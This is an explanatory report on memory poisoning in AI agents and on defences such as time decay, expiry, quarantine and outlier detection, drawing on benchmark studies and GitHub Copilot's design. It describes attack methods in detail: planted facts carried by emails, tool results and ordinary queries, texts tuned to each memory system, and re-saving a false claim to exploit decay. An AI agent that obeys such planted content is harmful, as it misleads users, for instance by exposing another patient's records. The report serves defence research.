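# Time decay, quarantine after failures and outlier detection as defences for AI agent memory

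## How an agent's memory works and how it can be poisoned

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or edit a file. The model retains nothing between sessions, so developers attach a memory store, a database in which the agent saves facts, user preferences and records of past tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes all have memory stores. With one, an agent doesn't have to ask for the same information twice and can reuse a procedure that worked before.

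In memory poisoning, an attacker adds a harmful entry to the agent's memory store to mislead the agent later. In February, Microsoft (2026) described an outsider planting "unauthorized instructions or 'facts'" in an assistant's memory, which the assistant then treats like the user's own preferences. Some defences are meant to keep such entries out, and others to find those that get in, based on their age, the failures that follow their use, or how little they resemble the entries around them.

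### The life of one entry

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to look things up in patient records. In one session, the agent processes an administrative document with a typing error and saves the note "Patient 114's chart is in file 141," although file 141 belongs to a different patient.

Memory systems save notes in different forms. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems. Mem0 uses a language model to extract short facts from the session. A-MEM keeps much of the session's text as a note and links it to related notes. Graphiti breaks the session into entities and relations and adds these to a graph. Letta keeps a small core memory always in the model's context and a separate archive outside it. Memora links extracted facts back to the conversations they came from.

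Most systems then compute an embedding of the entry, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. Three weeks later a nurse asks for patient 114's current prescriptions. The system computes an embedding q of her request and compares it with the embedding e of each entry, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The score approaches 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, which for a good embedding model means that the texts are about the same subject. In the next step, called retrieval, the system takes the k highest-scoring entries, usually between three and twenty, and puts their text into the model's context alongside the nurse's request. The note about file 141 scores high because it concerns patient 114's chart, and the score does not depend on whether the note is true.

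The model now has a false entry in its context that links patient 114 to file 141. The entry seems relevant, so the model opens the file and reports another person's prescriptions. When the session ends, the memory system saves a new entry recording that the task was completed and that patient 114's prescriptions were found in file 141. The store now contains the error twice, and the second copy looks like a record of a successful task.

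*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory's life into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. The division is useful because the best phase to intervene in may not be the one where the problem started.

### How bad entries get in

The hospital's note came from an honest mistake. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied deliberate poisoning and built a benchmark for it, MPBench. They began with the events that cause an agent to write to memory at all, and identified four write channels:

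- Explicit instruction. Some text in the agent's context tells it to remember a thing, and the agent saves it as worded.
- Standing policy. The system prompt, which holds the developer's fixed instructions, tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the model judges incoming material against that rule.
- Compaction. When a conversation outgrows its limit or a session ends, the model summarises it, and the summary goes into memory.
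- Experience turned into procedure. After finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a skill for later use.

When incoming text explicitly instructs the agent to store something, that text determines what is stored. In the other channels, the model chooses what to store, so a false statement can enter memory simply because it looks worth keeping. Dash and colleagues note that agents typically don't check what the model has chosen to store before writing it to memory.

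Attackers with very different levels of access can use these channels. MPBench assumes an outsider who cannot access the memory store directly or pose as the user, and who can only place text where the agent will find it, such as in a web page, document, email or tool output. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested false facts delivered by email or calendar invitation, using five agents and four language models. The agents stored about 98% of the false facts, which then changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time.

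Where many users share one store, an ordinary user can poison it for the rest. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* with an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker only sends requests and the agent itself generates and saves the misleading records. One of their test agents worked on hospital data, and the attack aimed to make a question about one patient lead to another patient's records, as in the running example. An earlier attack, described by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) in *AgentPoison*, required the attacker to write a few entries straight into the store, which is realistic when an agent draws on a knowledge base that anyone can edit.

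Agents also poison their own memory by mistake. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark on poisoning and repair, opens with an agent that registers new suppliers and stores a temporary instruction as a permanent rule. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim with more confidence than the user had. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less. Errors like these may be indistinguishable from attacks once they are in the store, which is an argument for defences that do not depend on detecting malice.

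### How often poisoning works

Studies of memory poisoning often report two measures. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's content gets into the store or, in some studies, reaches the model's context. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. Studies count these differently. Chen and colleagues counted retrievals as injections and reported a rate of 82%, with 63% for the whole chain up to the harmful action. Dong and colleagues counted an injection whenever the agent produced the intended false reasoning in reply to one of the attacker's requests, which happened 98.2% of the time. The same false reasoning appeared in 76.8% of the answers to the victim's later questions.

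The MINJA figures are probably too high for a busy system, because the memory stores began empty or with four honest entries. Raising the number of honest requests from 25 to 100 cut attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but success stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and in a web shop.

MPBench is larger, with 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack. Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent encounters the planted text while performing a task, and a judging model then checks the agent's memory for it. In the second, the agent receives a new request on a related subject, and the judge checks whether the planted content affects its behaviour. Dash and colleagues call the storage rate the "attack success rate", but it is an injection success rate as defined above. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw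 stored the planted content in 34.25% of cases and Hermes in 66.67%. Of the stored entries, 17.40% affected later behaviour in OpenClaw and 64.70% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates within each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

The agents used the same language model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls the search tool. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which makes it good at long tasks but also easier to poison.

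Memory poisoning still works against a newer model. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) reran MPBench in November with GPT-5.6 Luna and their own memory system, MilaMem. They put the poisoned entries directly into the store, so their test covers only what happens after storage. With no extra checks, 60% of answers followed the planted memories, rising to 75% for the most effective class of attack.

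Two sessions are a short span for studying lasting harm, though. MemoryDojo, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, consists of 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. The agent retrieves from memory before each task and writes to it afterwards. The attacker plants one text in one tool result, usually in the opening session, and does nothing more. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stay within one field of work, such as banking or travel.

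| Memory system | Planted content stored (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Attacker's goal reached (% of later tasks) | Goal reached at least once later (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |

Four of the five systems almost always store the planted content, but they differ in what happens afterwards. Graphiti retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned on request. The content reached Letta in few runs, but the share of tasks it reached is almost as high as the share of runs, so once present it seems to have stayed for most of the sequence. A likely reason is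 that Letta's core memory is always in the model's context.

When Yang and colleagues used another model to tune the planted text to each memory system, the share of runs affected at least once rose to between 30% and 71%. The tuned texts also worked on three other models (GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash). The systems ranked differently from model to model, but Graphiti was always the least affected.

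MemoryDojo also contains direct evidence of copying. Among the A-MEM sessions that retrieved poisoned content, about 40% with the untuned text and about 63% with the tuned text retrieved at least one entry written or altered after the original attack.

Planted content can lose influence even without a defence. In longer sequences that mixed fields of work, it affected a smaller share of tasks as more sessions passed, except in Letta, where the share stayed at around 15%. When the store already contained about 50 earlier conversations, the share of later tasks affected fell to about 5% or less in every system, and to zero in Letta. Legitimate entries compete with planted ones for the few places in the model's context. Even so, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the Memora runs.

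### Why screening one session is not enough

Inspecting what the agent reads and does, and blocking anything suspicious, would find little to stop in the hospital example. In the session that produces the note, nobody asks about patient 114 and the agent does nothing wrong. Three weeks later, a nurse makes an honest request, and the document with the typing error is no longer in view. Microsoft (2026), in a June account of its own safeguards, attributes the power of a delayed attack to this gap between exposure and execution. As Lin and colleagues point out, detection confined to a single turn cannot observe both.

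MemoryDojo allows an estimate of how much such a test would miss. In the A-MEM runs with tuned text, the attacker's goal appeared in the session where the agent met the text in 19% of runs. It appeared in at least one later session in 71%. (Yang and colleagues count sessions and not days, so their results do not show what weeks of calendar time would do.)

Filters at the point of entry are also worse at catching attacks phrased as plain statements, such as "Patient 114's chart is in file 141", than those phrased as instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four filters for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or similar signals, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or task records. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they used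 the same method with a ChatGPT model, which flagged 85% of planted texts phrased as instructions and 6% of those phrased as plain statements.

A filter can catch more attacks by flagging more entries, but it then wrongly flags more honest ones too. The false positive rate is the share of honest entries that a defence wrongly flags. In the MPBench tests, PromptArmor caught 67.67% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. CommandSans, another of the four, caught 52% and wrongly flagged 45% of honest inputs. In a store with 10,000 honest entries and ten poisoned ones, even a defence with PromptArmor's rates would flag about 100 honest entries and seven poisoned ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

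Microsoft concludes that retrieval is itself a decision about risk. An entry that was safe to store can go stale or turn out to be wrong, so the system should check it again before using it.

### Three kinds of evidence

Age is the easiest evidence to use, since the system needs only a date. Under time decay, an entry gradually loses weight as it gets older. The weight may affect the entry's place in retrieval, or it may be a trust score, usually from 0 to 1, for how far the system relies on the entry. With a half-life of h days, the weight after t days is 2^(−t/h) of the original, so with a half-life of ten days the hospital's note would have a little under a quarter of its weight when the nurse asks. Under expiry, the system deletes an entry after a set time, as GitHub Copilot Memory does with memories that go unused for 28 days. Neither rule requires anyone to recognise an attack, but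 both also weaken or delete entries that are still true, such as a record of a drug allergy. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker can act just before the victim's request, while the entry is still new.

Past results are more direct evidence of whether an entry is good. The system logs which entries it retrieved for each task, and an evaluator (a person, a program or another model) judges whether the task succeeded. If the nurse reports that the prescriptions belong to someone else, the log shows that the agent retrieved the note about file 141. It also shows every other entry retrieved for that task, most of them harmless, so the system has to work out which one caused the failure. This method works only if someone notices the failure. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the shopping agent saved only successful tasks, because a buyer can easily see whether the right item arrived. The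 hospital agent saved every task, because it had no users who could judge its answers.

Outlier detection can flag an entry without waiting for it to age or cause a failure. The system measures some property of each entry, such as the distance between its embedding and those of known legitimate entries, and flags the ones outside the normal range. How well this works depends on the attack. AgentPoison places its entries in a region of embedding space away from the legitimate ones, which a detector could notice. Dong and colleagues plotted the embeddings of MINJA's records and found them thoroughly mixed with legitimate records. The hospital's note would be even harder to detect, because a true note about a chart that had moved would look the same.

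### Lowering, withholding and deleting

ITPro reports that the security company Forcepoint has proposed giving each memory a risk score. The system would then reject high-risk memories, quarantine them, mark them as untrusted or ask the user to confirm them. For an entry already in the store, the options are to lower its weight, quarantine it or delete it.

Lowering the weight leaves the entry in use. The note about file 141 drops down the ranking, and a better entry about patient 114 may take its place. If the store has no better entry, the note can still reach the model. A false alarm does little harm, because a true entry with a reduced weight remains available when nothing else fits the request.

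Quarantine withholds the entry from use but keeps it for review or restoration. The nurse's request no longer retrieves the note, and a records clerk can later compare it with the charts. Goel and colleagues tested the withholding step. A language model screened the retrieved entries and kept suspected poison from the agent without deleting anything from the store. This raised the share of attacks that failed to influence the answer from 40% to 82%. Screening entries before storage raised it to 85%, and using both checks raised it to 89%. Withholding entries at retrieval therefore protected almost as well as refusing to store them, and a wrongly flagged entry can still be recovered.

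Deletion is meant to be permanent, but when a user asks MilaMem to forget something, the system only hides the matching entries from search and keeps the text in a raw log, which is closer to quarantine. Goel and colleagues tested five memory systems. The best carried out 47% of requests to forget a fact, and three carried out none. Real deletion also loses any sound entry that was flagged by mistake, unless the system keeps a backup. It may not remove the error either, because copies can survive in summaries and later entries. The record of the nurse's completed task, for example, still points to file 141 after the original note is deleted.

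## Deleting unused memories after 28 days: GitHub Copilot Memory

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot. The assistant's memory store, Copilot Memory, is in public preview for all paying subscribers. Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. GitHub says the rule is meant to clear out stale information, but it also limits how long a poisoned entry can mislead the assistant.

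### What Copilot stores and how it checks it

Copilot saves facts about each repository, the folder that holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. These facts include coding conventions, build commands and which files have to change together. An agent that writes code, an automated code reviewer and a command-line tool all use them.

In January 2026, GitHub described the system in an engineering post, *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Its main example is a version number that appears in three files. The code reviewer notices that an experienced developer has updated all three together, and saves an entry with four fields:

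- Subject: API version synchronization.
- Fact: the version must match in the client code, the server code and the documentation.
- Citations: the file name and line number of each of the three places.
- Reason: a mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs.

When an agent later changes the number in one file, the entry directs it to the other two.

Copilot saves repository facts only while working for someone with permission to change the repository, then offers them to everyone who uses Copilot Memory there. Someone without that permission can't add facts directly, but a bad entry from one contributor's session can reach all of that person's colleagues. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced on 15 May that Copilot also saves personal preferences, such as how someone likes to word a description of a change. These apply to one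 user across repositories and affect nobody else.

In the design that GitHub described in January, Copilot starts each session by loading the repository's most recent entries into the model's context, rather than retrieving entries by similarity. The prompt instructs the model to check the lines an entry cites before applying it. If the lines contradict the entry or no longer exist, the model is encouraged to save a corrected version. If they support the entry and it proves useful, the model is encouraged to save it again, which gives it a new date. The check takes a few file reads, and GitHub found that it added no significant delay.

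GitHub had considered a background service that would remove duplicates, resolve conflicts and expire stale entries. It judged that this would be complex and expensive at its scale, and that Copilot would still have to check entries against the current code when using them.

The check compares an entry with its source, so it can't detect an error in the source. If the hospital's note about patient 114 had cited the administrative document with the typing error, the note would have passed, because the document gives the file number as 141. This matters less for many facts about software, because the code determines what the software does. But a repository fact can also concern the reason for a rule, which may not be clear from the code.

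Copilot checks preferences less rigorously. According to GitHub's current documentation, the citations for a preference may include quotations from the user, and Copilot "uses its best judgment" about whether the preference still applies. A quotation doesn't show whether the user still wants what they once asked for.

### The current rule and when the wording changed

GitHub has described the 28-day limit in two ways. When it opened the public preview in early 2026, it wrote that memories "automatically expired after 28 days", without mentioning renewal. In March, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* repeated the rule in almost the same words.

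Copilot deletes only entries that go unused, according to GitHub's current documentation. GitHub adds that the 28-day timer "may reset whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry". The same rule appears in the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. An entry that Copilot keeps validating and using can therefore survive indefinitely.

GitHub was already using the new wording when preferences were available only to individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers, a stage that began on 15 May. GitHub therefore changed the wording after early March, probably in the spring or summer of 2026. Its May announcements about Copilot Memory don't mention a change to the limit, and the behaviour may not have changed. Under the January design, an agent could already save a useful entry again with a new date, so each copy could expire after 28 days while the fact stayed in the store.

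GitHub does not explain why a validated use only "may" reset the timer, or whether loading an entry into the context counts as use.

Repository owners can also delete facts by hand in the settings, and users can delete their own preferences there, as GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for your personal account* explains. According to VS Code's documentation, asking the agent to forget a cloud memory downvotes it but does not permanently delete it. The repository-wide off switch described in GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) stops Copilot from saving or reading facts but leaves the existing ones in place. Someone who suspects poisoning therefore has to delete the entry in the settings to be sure it is gone.

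### GitHub's test with false memories

GitHub tested the citation check by planting false facts in repositories. The facts contradicted the code, and their citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that in all test cases the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and replaced the false entries with corrected ones.

GitHub did not publish the number of repositories, planted facts or sessions. It also did not report what share of false entries the agents caught or what share of true entries they rejected. The sample size matters even if no agent failed, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence) after ten independent cases without a failure, compared with 0.3% after 1,000.

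The planted facts were also the kind that a citation check should catch most easily, because an agent that tries to open a nonexistent line learns at once that something is wrong. A harder test would include false entries that cite real, relevant code which neither confirms nor refutes them. GitHub reported no results for such entries.

GitHub published figures on how much memory helps ordinary users. Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on the code reviewer's comments rose from 75% to 77%. In a separate evaluation, GitHub filled the store with entries from earlier tasks and deliberately included too many from abandoned work. Memory still raised the reviewer's precision by 3% and its recall by 4%. This is reasonable evidence that honest but outdated entries don't cancel out the benefits, though we can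 infer little from it about entries written to mislead.

None of these tests measured the effect of the 28-day limit. The agents corrected the planted facts when they came to use them, and GitHub did not report a comparison with a longer limit or no limit.

### Why expiry may come too late

Copilot checks an entry's citations before acting on it, so the check can prevent even the first harm. Expiry removes an entry only after 28 days without renewal, so it mainly clears away entries that nobody needs, including those that keep failing the check.

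A simple calculation shows how little protection expiry gives on its own. Suppose that a bad entry is in the store and that each relevant request retrieves it with probability 0.14, independently of the others. The chance that one request does not retrieve it is 0.86, so the chance that 28 requests retrieve it at least once is

1 − 0.86^28 ≈ 0.985, or about 98.5%.

With one relevant request a day, the entry would almost certainly reach the model before a fixed 28-day limit removed it. The chance of retrieval is 53% after five requests, and would still be 65% with a seven-day limit. A busy repository with ten relevant requests a day would reach 28 requests in less than three days.

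The figure of 0.14 is only illustrative. A fresh entry in Copilot could have a much higher probability, because the January design loads the newest entries in every session. Real requests also tend to come in runs on the same subject, so an entry might go unretrieved for weeks and then be retrieved several times in a day.

Retrieval doesn't always lead to harm, since the model may ignore the entry or reject it after the check. A fixed limit mainly reduces how many times harm can recur. In the example, the store would return the entry about four times on average before deleting it. Without a limit, it could keep returning the entry for years.

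### How renewal can keep a bad entry alive

Renewal protects useful facts from deletion, but it also protects false ones that pass the check. Let r be the chance that an entry gets renewed on any given day. The store deletes the entry after the first run of 28 days without renewal, and the average time until that happens is

((1 − r)^(−28) − 1) / r days.

If every retrieval in the example renews the entry, r is 0.14 and the average lifetime is about 480 days. A check that stops some retrievals lowers r. The table assumes one relevant request a day and a check that leaves a rejected entry in the store without renewing it.

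| Share of retrievals that the check stops | Chance that the entry passes at least once in 28 days | Average lifetime with renewal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 480 days |
| 50% | 86.9% | 95 days |
| 90% | 32.6% | 35 days |
| 99% | 3.8% | 29 days |

With a strong check, the limit works nearly as it would without renewal. With a weak check, the entry lasts more than a year, and the store returns it about 67 times on average. Copilot should do somewhat better than the figures in the table, because its agents can correct or downvote an entry that fails.

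The calculation is optimistic because it treats each check as an independent chance to catch the error. The model reads the same entry and the same lines of code each time, so an entry that passes once will probably pass again. The first row of the table applies to any false entry that reliably passes, however well the check performs on others.

In the January design, renewal also makes an entry more likely to appear in the next session, because it gives the entry a new date and Copilot loads the most recent entries first. A false entry that passes the check is therefore kept longer and is more likely to be loaded.

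### OWASP's advice on expiry

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025. The list includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06). *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the nine guidelines for this risk and applies them to a health-tracking agent that Velida, its author, built as a side project. One guideline is "Expire unverified memory to limit poison persistence."

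The guideline covers unverified memory and GitHub's rule covers unused memory, but the two overlap because Copilot's timer resets only after a successful validation. In Copilot, the agent's own check is enough to renew an entry. Under another guideline, memories that could have serious effects should have two separate signals, such as a score for the entry's source and a tag showing that a person has verified it, before the system uses them.

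OWASP also warns against automatically feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory, because errors can then reinforce themselves. Copilot comes close to doing this when it saves validated entries again. The citations reduce the risk by tying each renewal to the code, but they help less with preferences, where the only evidence may be a quotation from an earlier conversation.

The guidelines Velida quotes do not specify a number of days, though one is to keep sensitive data for less time. His own agent had no limit on stored conversations. He proposes 90 days by default and perhaps 30 for conversations about sensitive health matters, but he did not test either figure.

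OWASP presents expiry as a way to limit how long poisoned memories persist, which fits the exposure calculation. Its later article *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Malicious content from an installed package could reach the agent's memory and influence later sessions in other projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, where they had carried unusual authority. This weakened harmful entries from the first session, which an expiry date could not have done.

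### What forgetting by age costs

Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, measured how much useful information a memory loses when it discards old entries, separately from the quality of retrieval. In each of 300 trials, the memory received ten short facts one after another but had room for only five. Huang then asked two questions. For each question, a retrieval rule picked three of the stored facts, and Huang recorded whether the needed one was among them.

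When the memory kept only the five most recent facts, retrieval found the needed fact for 46.8% of questions. All 319 failures occurred because the memory had already discarded the needed fact, so replacing word-matching search with embedding-based search made no difference. When the memory kept every fact, both methods found the needed one every time.

Huang also tried other rules for what to keep. The random rule admitted each new fact with a probability of one half and dropped the oldest when the memory was full. The frequency rule dropped the fact whose words had been rarest so far. A final rule used the answer key, which a real agent would not have, to keep out facts not needed for any question. The table shows how often the search found the needed fact, by the number of facts that had arrived after it.

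| Rule for keeping facts | 0–2 later facts | 3–5 later facts | 6–9 later facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the most recent | 100% | 58.5% | 0% | 46.8% |
| Random | 52.1% | 57.2% | 36.4% | 46.8% |
| Frequency | 93.1% | 45.3% | 11.1% | 45.8% |
| Answer key | 100% | 97.5% | 31.2% | 70.3% |

Keeping the most recent facts and keeping a random selection gave the same overall result, but the two methods failed on different questions. Deletion by age kept all of the newest facts and lost all of the oldest, so it suits a task only if old information is rarely needed.

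The loss also made answers less accurate. A small language model answered 36.3% of questions correctly with the five most recent facts and word-matching search, compared with 73.7% when it saw all ten facts. It scored 74.7% when given only the needed fact, so the nine irrelevant facts did almost no harm. Huang repeated the retrieval test with questions about ordinary English text. The embedding search found the right sentence 97.7% of the time when every sentence was kept and 53.3% when only the last five were.

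The study is limited as evidence about Copilot because Huang's memory system discarded facts when it ran out of room, not after a set number of days, and using a fact did not renew it. The trials were also short and contained no false facts, so they measured the harm from deletion but not its security benefit.

Copilot also has a way to recover deleted facts, which Huang's memory lacked. If it deletes a true fact about a repository, the code that supported the fact is usually still there, so an agent can work the fact out again. The loss is greater for a procedure that developers need once a year, because the entry will expire between uses and the agent will have to rediscover the procedure each time. In a hospital, a patient's drug allergy may go unmentioned for months, and if the deleted entry was the only record, the information can't be recovered. Lowering an entry's weight as it ages,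 instead of deleting it, avoids that permanent loss.

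## Lowering trust with age: a defence for a medical records agent

Developers first made agents favour recent memories because these are often the most relevant. *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated a small town of 25 characters, scored every memory on its similarity to the current situation, its importance as rated by a language model, and how recently the character had retrieved it. The recency score fell by 0.5% per hour of game time, so it halved in just under six game days. The system scaled each score to between 0 and 1 and added the three with equal weight. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this formula.

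Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed a forgetting curve from psychology to make a companion chatbot seem more natural. The share of a memory that remains after time t is

R = e^(−t/S)

where S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1. Each time the chatbot recalls the memory, S rises by 1 and t returns to zero, so a memory recalled four times fades five times more slowly than a new one. A false entry would benefit from this too, much as renewal can keep one alive in Copilot.

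The open-source agent OpenClaw has a simpler form of time decay. Its *Memory configuration reference* describes a setting, off by default, that halves an entry's search score every 30 days. The main memory file and other undated notes are exempt, so a poisoned entry there would not lose score with age. OpenClaw offers the setting as a way to boost recent material, not as a defence.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues proposed using time decay for security. Their agent answers questions about hospital records by writing short programs that query the database, and all staff share its memory store. They tested the agent against MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues that poisons memory through ordinary requests.

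### How the defence scores an entry

Each entry contains a past question, the background knowledge that went with it and the code that answered it. Before the agent handles a new request, a guard searches the request for suspicious keywords and control characters, and can ask a language model to look for subtler signs of an attack. After the agent answers, the guard checks whether the code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer matches the correct one in the dataset. These checks produce a trust score from 0 to 1.

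A second layer adjusts the score. It checks the answer against the dataset's labels, searches for dangerous code and the wording of known attacks, and can rerun the code in an isolated environment. The system stores the entry only if the final score is high enough and no critical check has failed.

When a later request arrives, the system lowers each entry's trust score according to its age. It leaves out entries whose reduced score is below a cut-off and entries that match the wording of known attacks. It ranks the rest by a combination of trust and similarity to the request, and puts the top few into the model's context as worked examples. Entries below the cut-off stay in the store, so this step is a form of quarantine, but a separate clean-up step can delete old entries with low scores.

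Comparing answers with labels is hard outside a laboratory. The test questions came with known answers, but a nurse asks for patient 114's prescriptions because she doesn't have them. If a hospital had a trusted source for every answer, it could use that instead of the agent. In deployment, the initial score would therefore usually have to depend on the weaker checks, such as whether the code looks safe and relevant.

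### How long an entry lasts

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues don't give a formula or a rate for the decay. The usual choice is exponential decay:

trust(t) = initial trust × 2^(−age / half-life)

An entry stays in use until its trust falls to the cut-off, which takes

half-life × log₂(initial trust / cut-off).

The table shows this for a cut-off of 0.5, which the researchers used in a simulation of retrieval. The 30-day half-life is OpenClaw's default and does not come from the study.

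| Initial trust | Time in use, in half-lives | Time in use with a 30-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30 days |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 20 days |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 8 days |

Small differences in the initial score have a large effect on how long an entry lasts. An honest entry scored 0.8 drops out after 20 days, while a poisoned entry that the guard mistakenly scored 1.0 lasts for 30. If the system saved both on the same day, the agent would have only the poisoned one from day 20 to day 30.

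Decay also favours whoever wrote last. When two entries decay at the same rate, the ratio between their trust scores stays constant, and an entry that is one half-life younger needs only half the initial trust to match the older one. Suppose the hospital's store contains a correct note about patient 114's chart, which had an initial score of 1.0 and is 60 days old. The false note about file 141 had an initial score of 0.9 and is 21 days old. With a 30-day half-life, the correct note has fallen to 0.25 and the false one to 0.55. Only the false note is above the cut-off, although it started with the lower score.

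The same rule gives the right result if the chart really has moved and the newer note is a correction, but the system can't distinguish these cases by date. An attacker who can write repeatedly can also keep a false claim recent by saving it again, while staff may have no reason to resave the correct one.

Ranking by trust as well as similarity adds to the advantage of new entries. The study doesn't specify how it combines the two, but if the system multiplies them, an old entry with similarity 0.9 and trust 0.6 would score 0.54. It would rank below a less relevant new entry with similarity 0.7 and trust 1.0, which would score 0.7.

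The extreme case is a memory that always treats the newest entry as correct. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) simulated such a memory and found that a single false entry replaced a fact that four trusted entries had supported. Exponential decay is less extreme, because an older entry can still outrank a newer one if its initial trust was much higher or the gap in age is short.

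### Two test runs with opposite results

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues predicted that a store protected in this way would show "self-healing properties", with attacks succeeding less often as poisoned entries aged and lost trust. They tested the defence against a set of 101 poisoned requests, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each run, the same model acted as agent and guard.

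With GPT-4o-mini, the memory layer rejected all 23 candidate entries, which had scores from 0 to 0.4 and a mean of about 0.28. The layer blocked only two of the 101 poisoned requests, and the researchers think the guard had stopped many of the others earlier. The rejected entries included honest ones. The agent ended the run with an empty memory, which prevented poisoning but made the memory store useless.

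With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the layer accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave every one of them the maximum score of 1.0. The 69 rejected entries scored between 0.28 and 0.40. Of the accepted entries, 54 were malicious and 28 were honest, so the wide gap in scores was not a sign of good judgement. In simulated retrieval, a cut-off of 0.5 removed none of the 82 accepted entries.

The layer may have barely distinguished honest entries from poisoned ones. If each of the 101 poisoned requests produced one candidate, the other 50 candidates were honest, and the layer accepted 56% of the honest entries and 53% of the poisoned ones. The study doesn't give this breakdown, so these percentages are rough estimates. The 54 poisoned entries it accepted also contained a keyword that the guard was supposed to look for, and the researchers don't explain how these entries got past the guard.

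Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues blame the model's overconfidence. In their view, the defence measured how sure the model was of an entry, which a well-phrased attack can influence. Singh found the same weakness in a system that estimates reliability from wording. The system gave false statements phrased with authority a mean reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged statements. Singh wrote the test statements, so the result shows that such a score can be manipulated, but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

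Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a protected database before storing any claim that a patient's records have moved to another identifier. This is more practical than checking every answer, because a hospital may not know the answer to a nurse's question in advance, but it should know which file belongs to which patient.

Neither run tested the prediction about self-healing. In the first, the store was empty, so there was nothing to decay. In the second, every accepted entry still had its full score of 1.0 when the researchers simulated retrieval, so age had not lowered any scores. The researchers had predicted how attack success would change over later honest requests, but they did not report this for either run.

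More time would not have helped much in the second run. All 82 accepted entries started with the same score during a single run, so under exponential decay they would reach the cut-off at almost the same time. The agent could use all 54 malicious entries until then, when it would lose the 28 honest ones as well. The malicious entries would be removed first only if the decay rate depended on something besides age, such as how suspicious an entry looks, as in a defence called DREAM.

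### How honest entries protect the agent

The study's clearest results come from experiments without the defence, in which the researchers varied what was in the store before the attack. They used one pair of patients and 50 variants of the attack. The attacker sent two requests, then the agent received a clean question about the victim, with up to three retrieved entries in its context.

When the store started empty, the attack succeeded in about 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers then repeated the attack with six legitimate entries already in the store, four of them general health queries and only two about the victim. Attack success fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and 0% with Llama.

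With GPT-4o-mini, the honest entries mostly kept the planted ones out of the context. The injection success rate, which here reflects how often planted content was retrieved, fell from 100% to 26.67%. This agent compares texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, rather than by embeddings. The planted entries mentioned a second patient's number and the clean question did not, so honest entries about the victim were a closer match.

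Llama's injection success rate stayed close to 100%. For this model, the researchers describe the rate as the share of planted requests that the memory accepted, so it doesn't show how many reached the context. They suggest that Llama followed the correct examples it retrieved instead of the planted instruction. More correct examples had accumulated in its memory during the experiment, so the six original entries alone don't explain the drop to 0%.

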